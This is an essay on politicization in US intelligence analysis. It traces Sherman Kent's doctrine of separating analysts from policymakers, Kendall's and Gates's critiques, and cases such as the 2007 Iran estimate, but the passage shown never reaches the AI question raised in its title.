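# Safeguards of Analytic Objectivity in Intelligence Services, and Whether They Carry Over to AI

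## What analysts do for policymakers, and what politicization means

Intelligence analysts interpret information about foreign countries, much of it secret, for policymakers, the officials who decide what a government does abroad. In papers called assessments, analysts state what is probably happening and what is likely to happen next. Policymakers usually have policies under way already, and some conclusions suit those policies better than others. Politicization is the distortion of an assessment to suit a policy, a leader or an ideology. The government historian Michael Warner (2019) recounts in *Politicization and Advantage* that Congress amended the National Security Act in 1992 to require analysis that is objective and "independent of political considerations". US intelligence agencies have tried to protect that independence by keeping analysts at some distance from policymakers, holding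 analysis to written standards, and appointing ombudsmen to hear complaints of bias.

The U.S. intelligence community has eighteen agencies, almost all of which belong to a department with its own policies. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), for instance, works for the secretary of state. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has no parent department, so its analysts could traditionally contradict State or Defense without harming their careers. In *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, the political scientist Richard Betts (2025) fears that this autonomy is gone. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) oversees all the agencies, and the DNI's office, the ODNI, includes the National Intelligence Council (NIC). The NIC writes on behalf of every agency, and its most authoritative papers are National Intelligence Estimates. The judgments that matter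 most to the president go into the President's Daily Brief. Julia Curlee (2026), a former CIA analyst who used to present the brief to the vice president, describes it in *What They Want to Hear* as the top of the whole system.

### From a question to an assessment

The 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear program shows the steps. By late 2006 Iran was pressing ahead with uranium enrichment, and some of the information behind the NIC's existing assessment was several years old. Members of Congress feared that the Bush administration was preparing for war, so they wrote a demand for a "comprehensive" Iran estimate into the annual defense act. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton 2013), a case study for the CIA's research center, describes what happened next.

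A national intelligence officer, the NIC's senior specialist on a region or subject, begins by writing terms of reference, which set the questions, the drafters and the schedule. The other agencies comment on them. An analyst, often on loan from the CIA, then writes a first draft from the raw reports of collectors, who intercept calls, run spies and photograph sites from satellites. A raw report comes with a description of its source and a warning about reliability, but nobody has yet weighed it against everything else the agencies know. Curlee writes that the purpose of analysis is to do this weighing.

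After the NIC has criticized the draft, the agencies "coordinate" it. Each agency reads it separately, and then their representatives meet to go through it line by line. For the Iran estimate, they held several such rounds, each lasting several days. They also agree on how much confidence to attach to each key judgment and discuss the sources with the collectors. The 2007 review was stricter than earlier ones because the NIC's 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons had been badly wrong. The heads of the collecting agencies now had to submit formal assessments of how credible their own sources were. An agency that still disagrees can record its view in the text. INR did so in the Iran estimate because it thought the country was unlikely to be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon before 2013, while the other agencies gave a range of 2010 to 2015.

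In June 2007 the draft was nearly finished, and its main conclusion was still the 2005 one, that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. Then significant new reporting came in. According to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, the drafters stopped to check it and rework their judgments, and an outside group tested a rival explanation of it. As the last step before delivery, the heads of the agencies meet under the DNI as the National Intelligence Board to approve the estimate. The final text, the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (November 2007), opens with the high-confidence judgment that Tehran had halted its nuclear weapons program in fall 2003. The agencies added, with a little less confidence, that Iran was at least keeping the option of nuclear weapons open. A footnote defined "program" as weapon design and covert enrichment, excluding the enrichment that Iran had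 declared as civil.

The administration was campaigning for sanctions against that same civil enrichment. President George W. Bush expected the finding to leak, so he ordered the key judgments released in December. In the uproar that followed, people overlooked the footnote. Treverton faults the drafters for framing the issue so narrowly without warning readers at the top about what they had left out. He also reports that the main finding stood and that intelligence chiefs were still repeating it in early 2012. In his memoirs, which Warner quotes, Bush wrote that he hoped the analysts had not been trying to influence policy.

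### Definitions and forms

Bush suspected the analysts, whereas the usual complaint is that leaders pressure them. Betts's work on politicization covers both problems. As summarized in the textbook chapter *How Do I Deal With Politicization?*, politicization is top-down when officials try to make analysis conform to policy, and bottom-up when analysts work their own political biases into it.

Jack Davis, in *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, a 2003 paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, covers both directions in a single definition. He calls an assessment politicized, and therefore unprofessional, if it reflects a "motivated effort to distort facts and judgments" for or against a policy, a political entity or an ideology. He also applies the word where nobody had a motive, if an analyst has conspicuously disregarded sound tradecraft (the working methods of analysis, such as describing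 sources and testing alternatives) and the result is distorted in the same way. Joshua Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, defines it more narrowly as the manipulation of estimates to reflect policy preferences, which requires someone to have manipulated them. A reviewer can apply the second part of Davis's definition to a paper without having to establish anyone's motive, but it can also attach a serious charge to ordinary bad work. Warner would keep the word for attempts to shade findings toward a preference, because a broad definition tempts partisans to use the word as a weapon.

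The most direct form of politicization is an order to change a conclusion. In Baghdad in March 2005, a general sat down at Curlee's laptop, deleted a graph that showed attacks rising, and told her to print the result for his call with the president an hour later. Such orders seem rare because they leave evidence and can cause a scandal. Rovner thinks leaders more often get their way by appointing an intelligence chief who already agrees with them.

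Policymakers risk less by hinting at the conclusion they want than by demanding it. Before the invasion of Iraq, Bush administration officials repeatedly asked the agencies to look for links between Baghdad and al-Qaida. Paul Pillar, who was then the national intelligence officer for the Near East, argues in *The Perils of Politicization* that the repetition was enough to bias the output. Even when analysts answered each request scrupulously, the material accumulated on one side of the question. Phrasing matters too, since asking where Iraq's weapons are, unlike asking about the status of its weapons programs, assumes that the weapons exist.

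Policymakers can also bypass an assessment without trying to change it. The Pentagon's Office of Special Plans, set up before the same war, sent raw intelligence to senior officials outside the normal channels. Rovner counts picking out convenient reports as politicization when leaders do it to show analysts which answers are acceptable. If a leader is merely looking for one supporting paper, Rovner calls this neglect of intelligence, a different failing. Pillar instead counts any public use of intelligence that misleads people in order to sell a policy.

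Retaliation targets staff, but it mainly affects future papers. In May 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, fired the acting head of the National Intelligence Council after he stood by an assessment that undercut the administration's case for deporting Venezuelans.

Distortion by analysts who oppose a policy is harder to document, but Warner gives a good example. From 1965 to 1970 CIA economists insisted, even as contrary signs accumulated, that North Vietnam was not moving arms through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville. An agency historian later interviewed surviving participants and found that some had been determined not to give the Pentagon or the White House an excuse to widen the war into Cambodia. Pillar expects such behavior to be less common than pressure from above, because objectivity is central to how analysts see themselves. Warner replies that nobody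 knows how common it is.

### Why leaders want the analysts' agreement

A policymaker who dislikes an assessment can ignore it. No law obliges a president to read one, and ignoring it is much safer than trying to change it. Rovner asks why leaders ever try to change assessments, and finds the answer in domestic politics. A leader commits publicly to a controversial policy and oversells it, claiming more and better information about a threat than the agencies have. Backing down would then hurt the leader politically. The leader also faces what Rovner calls a critical constituency, a domestic group with the power to wreck the policy or the leader's career, such as the voters, the leader's own party, the legislature or a single-issue lobby. To win this group's support, or at least prevent its opposition, the leader needs to show that the government's experts all agree.

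Intelligence agencies are especially useful for this purpose because they have a reputation for independence and outsiders cannot inspect the secret information behind their judgments. But an honest estimate full of caveats is unpersuasive, and open disagreement would be worse than no estimate at all. The leader therefore presses the agencies to agree and to drop their doubts.

In this account, leaders pressure intelligence agencies only when there is a public commitment, a critical constituency, and some prospect that the agencies will dissent. A leader who already has their support has no reason to push. The account therefore predicts that obscure subjects will stay free of pressure, and that a government may ignore its analysts for years and then pressure them when the politics change, as the Johnson administration did over Vietnam. Across three pairs of cases, Rovner found this account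 more satisfying than explanations based on analysts' personal or organizational closeness to policymakers, or on agencies' dependence on policymakers for money and standing. That is a small sample, and the model does not try to explain slanting that analysts begin themselves. If he is right, though, Sherman Kent's rule of keeping analysts apart from policymakers does not change a leader's motive for pressuring them.

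Pillar traces politicization to the hierarchy itself. Analysts work for people whose policies their judgments may undercut, and they know what those people want to hear, mostly from public statements. He would be surprised if this awareness did not color most judgments a little. Rovner, in SMU's interview *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, instead treats politicization as a sharp deviation from routine dealings between analysts and policymakers. The two views are compatible up to a point, since Rovner explains when leaders apply pressure and Pillar explains why judgments may drift even without it.

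### Why the charge is hard to prove

Much of what looks like pressure on analysts is legitimate. Davis says policymakers may change the question, ask for a harder look at assumptions and evidence, and order follow-up papers, even when they want support for views they already hold. They may also reject the analysts' answer, since they will bear the blame if the policy fails. Some disputes arise because analysts and policymakers respond differently to the same odds. Davis explains that an analyst who calls something unlikely usually means the odds are about three to one against, and is ready to move on. An official with a policy to advance sees a one-in-four chance and wants to keep pursuing the question. These disputes are worst over facts that somebody could know but nobody in Washington fully knows, such as what support a foreign ruler has secretly given to terrorists.

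The same conduct can therefore be interpreted in two ways. In the 1980s Robert Gates, then a deputy director of the CIA, edited drafts closely and sent many back. His supporters thought he wanted better work, while some of his analysts believed he would approve only hawkish papers. Rovner uses the episode to show why indirect pressure is hard to measure.

Proof would also require knowing what the analysts would have written under a leader with different wishes, which nobody can test. Pillar compares most intelligence judgments, such as how strong an army is or how close a relationship is, to a sliding lever that a slight influence can nudge. Managers may nudge these judgments without noticing, by asking tougher questions about unwelcome drafts than about welcome ones. The Belfer Center reported in 2009 that repeated investigations by Congress and independent commissions had never found evidence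 of politicization by analysts. Pillar's account is a reason for caution about that finding, because investigators who look for an order or a changed conclusion will miss most of what he describes. Rovner goes further and argues that the official American and British inquiries into Iraq were fundamentally wrong about what happened before the war.

The accusation of politicization is easy to make. The Belfer Center observes that it normally comes from whichever side dislikes the policy implications. Republicans made it in the 1990s when estimates of the missile threat to the United States changed in a way that suited President Clinton, and Democrats made it over Iraq. By 2025 each party was accusing the other of corrupting the agencies. Betts judges that abuse on the Trump administration's side far outweighs any lapses by intelligence staff, but he doubts that either side's evidence will persuade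 the other. Analysts can also weaken the charge by overusing it, and Davis warns them against making it whenever a manager overrules them.

### Objectivity and accuracy

Analysis is objective if the analyst followed the evidence and would have written the same thing for a leader who hoped for the opposite. Whether the conclusion turns out to be right is a separate question. An honest analyst working from thin or deceptive reporting will sometimes be wrong, and the National Intelligence Council warned readers of the Iran estimate that even its high-confidence judgments could be mistaken.

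A slanted judgment can also turn out to be true. In August 1964 analysts at the National Security Agency had to decide from unclear intercepts whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers a second time in the Gulf of Tonkin. An agency historian later called the decision an "analytic coin toss". The analysts reported an attack, which was what the Johnson administration wanted to hear, but later research suggests that there was none. Pillar suspects that the administration's wishes influenced the decision. If they did, the reasoning would have been just as unsound even if the attack had happened.

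It is also impossible to tell from an error alone why an analyst made it. During the Civil War, Allan Pinkerton gave the Union general George McClellan increasingly high counts of the Confederate army facing him, which suited McClellan's caution. Pinkerton was politically ambitious and may have been flattering his commander, but Rovner notes that Pinkerton's counting method was also so poor that he may have believed the numbers.

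The Iran estimate turned out better, but its accuracy alone does not clear the analysts of what Bush suspected. The June 2007 draft is better evidence, because it shows that the same team had been ready to tell him Iran was seeking nuclear weapons and changed its judgment only after new reporting arrived. The analysts could still have slanted the wording of the famous first line, but the draft is hard to reconcile with a plan to limit the president's options.

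## Sherman Kent's rule of separation, 1941–1967

The rule that analysts should work apart from policymakers comes mainly from Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who went into government research during the Second World War and later ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates. *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?* (Brown, 2020) describes Kent's name as practically a synonym for the standard model of how intelligence and policy should relate. Jack Davis, who worked in Kent's office from 1963 to 1967, wrote several accounts of how Kent's thinking developed.

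### From the wartime research branch to the State Department

In 1941 Kent joined the Research and Analysis Branch of what soon became the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime intelligence agency. Scholars filled the branch and worked mainly with libraries and index cards. In 1942 Kent's unit wrote a series of studies of North African ports and railways for the coming Allied invasion. *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis* (Davis, 2002) describes professors working through the night to meet the military's deadlines, and officers amazed that so much useful information existed.

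OSS closed in October 1945, and its 1,500 researchers went to the State Department, where Kent rose to acting director of the new Office of Research and Intelligence. The department had not wanted them, and its Foreign Service officers considered themselves the experts on foreign countries and had little respect for academics. The department decided to scatter the researchers among its regional policy bureaus, directly under the assistant secretaries. Kent's two superiors quit, and he resigned in mid-1946. That autumn he complained in the *Yale Review* that appointments and promotions had moved like a glacier, and that irreplaceable people "began to leave in the order of their importance to the organization". The passage appears in *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (Kent 1994), the CIA's collection of his essays.

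These are complaints about neglect and bad management. Davis gives no example from the episode of a policy bureau slanting a paper, yet slanting became Kent's central worry in his next book.

### The argument of 1949

Kent finished *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* in late 1947 and published it in 1949. According to Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, Kent was arguing against people at the State Department and elsewhere in Washington who saw no great value in an independent intelligence unit.

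The book rests on a division of labor. Analysts supply expert knowledge of the outside world, and officials who understand American politics use it to make policy. Analysts do not set objectives, draft policy or run operations. Kent wanted them to stand behind the people who do, "with the book open at the right page", and to point out any stubborn fact those people were neglecting. If policymakers asked, analysts could also examine alternative courses of action, but without indicating a choice. Willmoore Kendall, who reviewed the book that year, thought this whole conception of the job was mistaken.

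A service of this kind depends on its relationship with its users. McLaughlin (2009), in *Action Memorandum*, quotes Kent's view that "no phase of the intelligence business" matters more. Kent thought the relationship took constant effort and grew less reliable as the issues grew more important. He was sure that the Light Brigade's intelligence officer had survived its charge at Balaclava, and policymakers had similar reasons for distrust, since they would suffer if they acted on an analyst's mistake.

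Kent saw several problems with putting analysts inside the policy offices, as the State Department had done, though this was an obvious way to build trust. Busy officials would turn analysts into extra operators or overload them with trivial questions. Research standards would slip, and the desks covering different regions would stop coordinating. He thought good administration could fix these problems, at least in part, but not the tendency of analysis to bend toward what the boss wished or feared. He meant the humbler "slant" or "line" that any office develops, not necessarily official high policy. Analysts had enough trouble avoiding unsound judgments on hard questions, he argued, without also having to worry about which answer the boss wanted.

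Kent therefore proposed that the government keep analysts administratively separate from the people they serve, but that both sides "keep trying every known device" to make each familiar with the other's organization.

Kent thought analysts could be too close to policy, but that being too far from it was worse. Summaries of his work often leave this out. He wrote that analysts cannot serve policymakers without knowing their minds, having their confidence and getting the kind of guidance any professional gets from a client. He called intelligence useless if policymakers ignored it, whatever their reason.

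Kent opposed absorbing analysts into policy staffs, even though he considered distance from policymakers a worse fault than slanted analysis. He feared that absorbing them might prove "too heroic a cure for both disease and patient". His position makes sense if the choice depends on which fault people can correct. Analysts and policymakers can work to reduce the distance between them, but Kent thought nobody could remove the slant once an analyst's boss had a policy to defend. A government that separates its analysts and then neglects to guide them is therefore left with distance, the fault he considered worse.

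Kent also saw that analysts might give up on their own. He wrote that "intelligence is through" once they decide there is no sense in sending a policymaker anything that contradicts his preconceptions.

### The Office of National Estimates

In June 1950 the CIA's first analytic office failed to foresee North Korea's invasion of the South. President Truman then appointed General Walter Bedell Smith as Director of Central Intelligence, who headed the CIA and chaired the committee of agency chiefs. In November Smith created the Office of National Estimates under William Langer, Kent's former chief at OSS. Smith made Kent Langer's deputy, despite Kent's doubts about taking the job. Kent took over the office in 1952 and ran it until he retired at the end of 1967.

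Smith had imagined a staff of about 1,000 for the office, but Langer said he could manage with 60, and Kent kept it near that size. The office's Board of National Estimates had about a dozen senior members, among them professors, ambassadors, generals and lawyers. They had no administrative duties and spent their days reading the incoming intelligence and arguing over drafts that a professional staff of 25 to 30 prepared. The first estimates were short answers to sharply defined military questions. By the late 1950s, according to *Notes on Estimating*, a 1967 article by Keith Clark, the estimates had entered "a kind of baroque period" of detail and refinement.

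Kent's office did not belong to any department that had its own foreign policy or weapons program. Under Smith's rules, each estimate was the director's. The intelligence chiefs of the State Department and the armed services could argue with him but not outvote him, and a chief who still objected could put his own view in a footnote.

Kent thought the armed services showed why separation mattered. In the 1950s Air Force intelligence expected a large Soviet bomber force while the Air Force was asking for a large fleet of B-52s. Some senior Army officers held that a conventional war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact need not turn nuclear. To predict rapid escalation, Kent wrote, would have been "virtually to estimate the US Army out of business". He did not accuse the officers of cynicism. He wrote that they put the country first and the force that protected it second, and that as patriots they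 could not doubt the force was necessary. These cases support the 1949 argument better than anything that happened at State, because the judgments did match the employer's interests. But the account comes from Kent, who had spent years on the other side of those disputes.

How much guidance analysts got from policymakers depended heavily on who was president. Requests for estimates came from the National Security Council, the departments and sometimes the president himself. Under Eisenhower the council met on a regular schedule, and its briefing books routinely included or drew on estimates. Officials knew the president would see the analysts' judgments, so they had reason to talk to the analysts beforehand. For part of the 1950s, the CIA's head of analysis and State's director of policy planning, who had been at law school together, shared a car to work.

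Kennedy made decisions more informally, and estimates often arrived too late. Ray Cline, who ran CIA analysis in the 1960s, said that policymaking under Eisenhower had been like football, with a play for the analysts called in every huddle, and that under Kennedy it was like basketball. In late 1961 the CIA moved from central Washington to Langley, Virginia, which put analysts farther from policymakers. Davis thinks the move also added psychological distance.

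Even with separation, Kent's own director could interfere with his office's estimates. Harold Ford, a veteran of the office, describes a director who attacked an estimate in front of the agency chiefs because Kent had not consulted the policy officials who "really knew" the situation. The director ordered the office to see those officials and rewrite the paper, but later told Kent that the original had been right and that intervening had been a mistake. Ford does not name the director or the subject, so the story is hard to check, but it shows how easily an instruction to consult policymakers can turn into pressure to change an estimate's conclusions.

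### What "serious possibility" meant

An independent judgment is of little use if readers misunderstand it. Kent learned this within months of joining the office, as he recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent 1964). In March 1951 an estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds he had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was jolted, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean that an attack was much less likely than that.

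Kent then asked the other members of the Board, who had all approved the sentence, what odds they had meant by it. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20. The estimate was the office's twenty-ninth, and Kent wondered whether the Board had been "agreeing" for five months without any real agreement.

Kent and his colleague Max Foster, a Boston lawyer, set out to standardize the words analysts used for probability. Their first rule was that nobody should modify the word "possible", which they reserved for things that were neither certain nor ruled out and whose odds analysts could not judge. For everything else, they first listed eleven phrases and gave each a number, but the evidence in intelligence work was too poor to support such fine distinctions. They started again from the numbers and settled on five levels of probability.

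| Phrase | Chance that the statement is true |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

The bands leave gaps, so no phrase covers a 15 percent chance, for example. Kent cared less about these gaps than about making readers see that an event analysts call unlikely still has one chance in four of happening.

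The scheme never became official. Some colleagues laughed at it, and others took no interest. The strongest resistance came from those Kent called "poets", who held that language could convey only a general sense of likelihood and that numbers gave it a false precision. When one of them complained that Kent was turning the office into the biggest bookie shop in town, he replied that he would rather be a bookie than a poet. He admitted that they had one telling point, that many readers were poets too and would miss the exact meaning however carefully analysts wrote. A fixed list of terms would also have cramped the prose, and accepted synonyms kept multiplying. No one on the staff could tell General Smith, as he chaired the final meeting, that the wording he had just written was not allowed. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for what he called guerrilla tactics. ICD 203, the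 directive that now governs US analysis, does include a probability scale.

Vague wording also makes politicization easier. Policymakers can read the odds they prefer into a phrase like "serious possibility", and analysts who disagree can all accept it.

### Candor when nobody listens

In 1949 Kent had called ignored intelligence useless. By the mid-1960s he had seen policymakers ignore a good deal of it, and he took a milder view in "Estimates and Influence", a London talk published in 1968. He argued that foreign policy decisions also depend on domestic politics, public opinion and the mood of Congress, which are not for analysts to comment on. A policymaker may therefore find an estimate convincing and still decide against it. Kent concluded that analysts should aim to be relevant and above all credible, rather than influential, so that a policymaker who sets their work aside does so only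 because he must listen to someone else, and feels "thoroughly uncomfortable" about it.

Kent imagined how officials would receive an estimate on some banana republics. One finds it unnecessary because he has been saying the same thing all along. Another calls it misleading because it undercuts his policy. A third finds it irrelevant because he knows the cotton lobby will settle the matter. But others involved in the decision, often including the president, have only a layman's knowledge of the place and need the estimate. It also forces the second official to argue his case better. Kent therefore believed that an estimate can improve the debate even when the decision goes against it.

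This benefit disappears if readers catch the analysts slanting an estimate. Kent compared an estimate to a pyramid, with facts at the base and reasoning that narrows toward a conclusion at the top. Near the top, an analyst may take what Kent called a "clandestine peep ahead" and see a conclusion he doesn't like, perhaps because it would make him look soft on Communism, hurt his agency's budget, or help a policy he opposes. He then returns to the facts, gives some more weight and others less, and builds toward a safer conclusion. Kent warned that if readers find out, the estimate loses its credibility even with those who did not object to its conclusion. After a second or third time, the analysts' credibility is probably gone for good.

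The argument gives analysts a practical reason to be honest about unwelcome findings, since readers who lose trust in them over one paper will not listen to the next. However, Kent supported it with examples involving invented officials. He also asserted that disinterested estimates had often proved decisive, but did not name any.

Davis sees a retreat in Kent's later years, when Kent spoke more of independence and less of guidance, and warned a colleague that analysts who "go downtown" would start to serve power rather than truth. Cline and others at the CIA resisted him. The lecture notes from 1971 to 1973 that Davis (2003) examines in *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* suggest that the retreat was not complete. In them, Kent blamed the distance between analysts and policymakers for the failure of many warnings. In his account, analysts warn too often because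 they fear missing a disaster. Policymakers know this and discount what they hear, partly because even a minor crisis in a small country can mean meetings and cables for a hundred officials. Kent thought it neither honest nor prudent for an analyst to get their attention by claiming more than the evidence supports. He recommended "more talk between the two".

### Which premises are empirical

Evidence cannot refute Kent's belief that analysts should serve policymakers and leave the decisions to them, because it is a view about who ought to govern. The rest of his argument can be tested, since it depends on how people behave in offices.

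Kent was probably right that an employer's interests can bend analysis, as the quarrels with the armed services suggest. But his own wartime unit had worked closely with military commanders and done well. The commanders needed to know what a North African port could handle and had no reason to prefer one answer over another. Closeness may therefore do harm mainly when the boss is already committed to a conclusion, which would fit Rovner's finding that leaders press analysts after committing themselves in public.

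Kent also assumed that separation would free analysts from worrying about which answer policy officials wanted. It does stop those officials from controlling analysts' pay and promotion. But analysts still know what the president wants to hear, as Pillar noted, and the head of a separate agency still works for the president. Kent also predicted that good administration could never control slanting, but he offered little evidence for this. The written standards and ombudsmen introduced later are attempts to do some of what he thought administration could not.

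Kent's largest assumption was that trained analysts would keep their own preferences out of their work. Separation protects a paper from the boss's preferences but not from the author's own, and Kent's "peep ahead" includes the analyst who alters a finding because it would help a policy he dislikes. Kent relied on scholarly training to counter this, writing in 1949 that professional scholars and intelligence officers "are supposed to have had more training" than other people in guarding against their own intellectual frailties. He had taught his Yale students that when the evidence seems to force a single conclusion, they should ask whether that conclusion came from the material or from themselves.

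Training of this kind may help a person notice his own prejudices, but it does less about assumptions that the whole group shares. Kent's Board drew on a narrow group. Of its 13 members in 1964–65, eight had taught or worked at universities, and the colleges they had attended were mostly Yale, Harvard, Princeton and Oxford. Donald Steury, the CIA historian who edited Kent's essays, writes that the Board became notorious as a haven for liberal East Coast intellectuals, which raised its standing in some circles and isolated it in Washington. Kent saw the danger of uniformity, at least when it was imposed from outside. During the McCarthy years he warned that overly strict security screening would leave a staff as alike as the tiles on a bathroom floor.

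The Cuban estimate of September 1962 shows how little separation could do to correct assumptions that analysts shared. As Kent recounts in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), the estimate went through all the usual stages of review, at least eight of them, each with its own group of experts. The analysts concluded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put offensive missiles in Cuba because doing so would depart from Soviet practice and risk too much. The director, John McCone, doubted this, mostly on intuition, and pressed for reconnaissance flights. On October 14 a U-2 photographed the missiles.

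Neither Davis nor Steury traces the error to pressure from policymakers. When Kent later asked the president's four leading experts on the Soviet Union, all four said they had believed the estimate. In his lectures he used Cuba as an example of analysts and policymakers being too close, since both had reasoned the same way from the same history of Soviet caution. The analysts were by then in a separate agency across the river, but that had not prevented this closeness. Kent wrote in his notes that he doubted anything could be done about it.

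## The charge that separation makes analysis irrelevant, 1949–2026

Kent thought analysts and policymakers could overcome the distance between them if both sides worked at it. Willmoore Kendall, the political scientist who reviewed Kent's book in July 1949, thought the job Kent had given analysts would leave them with little to offer policymakers however hard they tried. Few people seem to have agreed with Kendall at the time, but many intelligence officers and policymakers have made some version of his complaint since the 1980s.

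### Kendall's review

Kendall had spent about a year running research on Latin America, at the State Department and then at the CIA's predecessor. He was a difficult colleague, and Davis reports that Yale paid him to give up his tenure. In his review, *The Function of Intelligence* (1949), he compares Kent, commenting on Washington from a safe distance, to the bird in *Peter and the Wolf*.

Kendall mainly complained that American intelligence had become obsessed with prediction. In April 1948 riots broke out in Bogotá while Secretary of State George Marshall was there for a conference, and the agencies seemed ashamed that they had not told him the day and hour in advance. Kendall thought they were treating the future as "a tape all printed up inside a machine", which analysts read out to the planners. He wanted analysts to help leaders change what happened.

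Kendall distinguished absolute from contingent prediction in a footnote. "General de Gaulle will come to power six months from today" is an absolute prediction. In a contingent prediction, the analyst identifies the factors that will determine whether and when de Gaulle comes to power, and explains how outside action could influence them. Brown describes contingent prediction as a method for outcomes that depend on several interacting variables, but this omits the point Kendall cared about, that Washington could change some of those variables itself.

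In an invented example, de Gaulle has a 70 percent chance of taking power if the United States cuts its aid to France and a 30 percent chance if it increases the aid. An official deciding about aid needs both numbers. An analyst who must give a single forecast has to guess what that official will do. If the analyst thinks the two decisions are equally likely, he averages the numbers and forecasts 50 percent, which is wrong under either policy.

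Kent had asked analysts to study the outside world and leave American politics to the officials who understood it. Kendall objected that their research then had to stop "at the 3-mile limit", where US territorial waters ended, even when the question they were studying extended into the United States. Intelligence reports never considered any American policy except the one in force, because the alternatives counted as domestic matters. In the example, if cutting aid were current policy, analysts would report the 70 percent but never the 30, so nobody could use their report to choose between the two policies.

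Kendall also thought Kent's analysts should be writing for the "politically responsible laymen" to whom the decisions belonged, not for planners in the bureaucracy. By laymen he apparently meant leaders in Congress as well as the president. Davis takes this as a sign that Kendall was far from the mainstream, and he found too little evidence to say that a Kent-Kendall debate took place. Kent had thanked Kendall in the book's preface for reading the manuscript, but he did not answer the review in his later writings.

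The book contains part of an answer, since Kent allowed analysts to compare courses of action if policymakers asked. Kendall doubted that policymakers would give analysts any guidance until analysts offered them more. Some of his contemporaries thought it irresponsible to mix the roles of analyst and policymaker in this way, and they had reason to worry. The gap between the 70 and the 30 is in effect a judgment on the policy, so an official who favors cutting aid has more reason to press analysts to change those two numbers than to change a general forecast.

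Policymakers also had doubts about analysts working closer to policy. Gomez (2023), in *Intelligence and Policymaking*, a paper for the think tank fp21, cites research by Roger Hilsman in the 1950s, which found that many officials disliked the idea of analysts exploring policy options. They believed that anyone who thought about options would pick the facts that favored one of them. This conflicts with *Synthesizing with Clients*, a 2010 article by Josh Kerbel and Anthony Olcott, which traces the fear of closeness entirely to the analysts.

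### Gates and the trenches

Robert Gates took charge of the CIA's analysis in 1982, after spending much of the 1970s on the president's foreign policy staff at the National Security Council (NSC). In *The CIA and American Foreign Policy* (Gates 1987), he complained that CIA officers could describe "in excruciating detail" how every country made its foreign policy except their own. He wanted each assessment to spell out what its judgments meant for US policy, and preferably to point out a threat or an opportunity that its readers faced. Analysts could not do this, he said, unless they were "down in the trenches with the policymakers". He claimed Kent as an ally, citing Kent's warning that one can pile armor on a knight until he is perfectly safe and completely useless.

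Gates (1989), who had worked in the White House, estimated in *An Opportunity Unfulfilled* that the four presidents he had observed, from Nixon to Reagan, received an "infinitesimal part" of published intelligence and only a fraction of what analysts wrote specifically for senior policymakers. More than 200 agencies competed for the president's attention, and the NSC staff alone processed about 10,000 papers a year that called for action. The President's Daily Brief was the only intelligence document that regularly reached him without an outsider's summary or comment. Analysts also could no longer count on being first with the news, because raw reports had gone electronically to the White House Situation Room since Kennedy's time, and the president sometimes saw them before the head of the CIA did.

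Gates concluded that the relationship between analysts and policymakers was "not close enough". He pointed to a change that had worked. From 1981, senior CIA analysts took the daily brief to the vice president, the secretaries of state and defense and the national security adviser, sat with them while they read it, and brought their questions back to the agency.

However, some of what Gates reports about presidents counts against his remedy of closer contact. Presidents resented forecasts that failed, new estimates that undercut policies they had built on old ones, and intelligence that Congress used against them. Lyndon Johnson once told a dinner guest about a cow named Bessie, who swung her filthy tail through a bucket of milk after he had worked hard to fill it. He said intelligence people did the same to a good policy. Johnson was not calling the analysts irrelevant, and Gates accepted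 that closer contact would not remove such complaints.

Gates also argued that distance from policymakers creates its own bias. By his account, when Secretary of State Alexander Haig said that the Soviet Union was behind international terrorism, CIA analysts set out to prove him wrong, and their early drafts left out extensive and well-documented Soviet support for terrorist groups. This is one side of a bitter quarrel. At Gates's Senate confirmation hearings in 1991, some of his former analysts accused him of slanting work on the Soviet Union himself. But the impulse he describes, to "poke an analytical finger in the policy eye", could plausibly come from keeping analysts and policymakers apart.

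Gates acknowledged that policymakers who work closely with analysts ask carefully phrased questions, withhold information and, on rare occasions, try to intimidate. As safeguards, he relied on the integrity of CIA officers, internal review and, above all, Congress, to which the agency sent some 5,000 reports in 1986. He reasoned that members of both parties would notice a slanted paper. They might well notice a one-sided conclusion, but they cannot tell from a finished paper what an analyst took out of the draft.

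Many analysts resisted Gates. In the mid-1980s, Davis taught a CIA course to experienced analysts and managers, who regularly cited Kent against Gates. Kent's last published words on the subject supported them. He had warned that analysts who try too hard to influence policy come to seem like just another policy voice, and an unwanted one.

Betts compared the Kent and Gates models and found a drawback in each. According to Gomez's summary of his view, separation strengthened analysts' culture of objectivity but made their work less relevant, because policymakers need analysis that bears on their own objectives, while closeness risks politicization. His fears for the CIA's autonomy show that by 2025 Betts was more worried about losing the independence that separation had protected.

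### Opportunity analysis

Davis wanted analysts to be able to answer Kendall's objection without becoming policy advisers. He argued in 1992 that Kent's and Kendall's doctrines were compatible, and he promoted "opportunity analysis", a type of paper that drew on both. *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis 2002) gives a definition from the National Strategy Information Center, a research group. Under that definition, the paper identifies openings for advancing US interests, the vulnerabilities of foreign leaders and movements, the factors the United States can influence, and the likely results of particular American actions. Douglas MacEachin, who ran CIA analysis from 1993 to 1995, compared the analyst to a football scout, whose job is to study the opponent's strengths and weaknesses so that the coach can plan a way to win, not to predict the final score.

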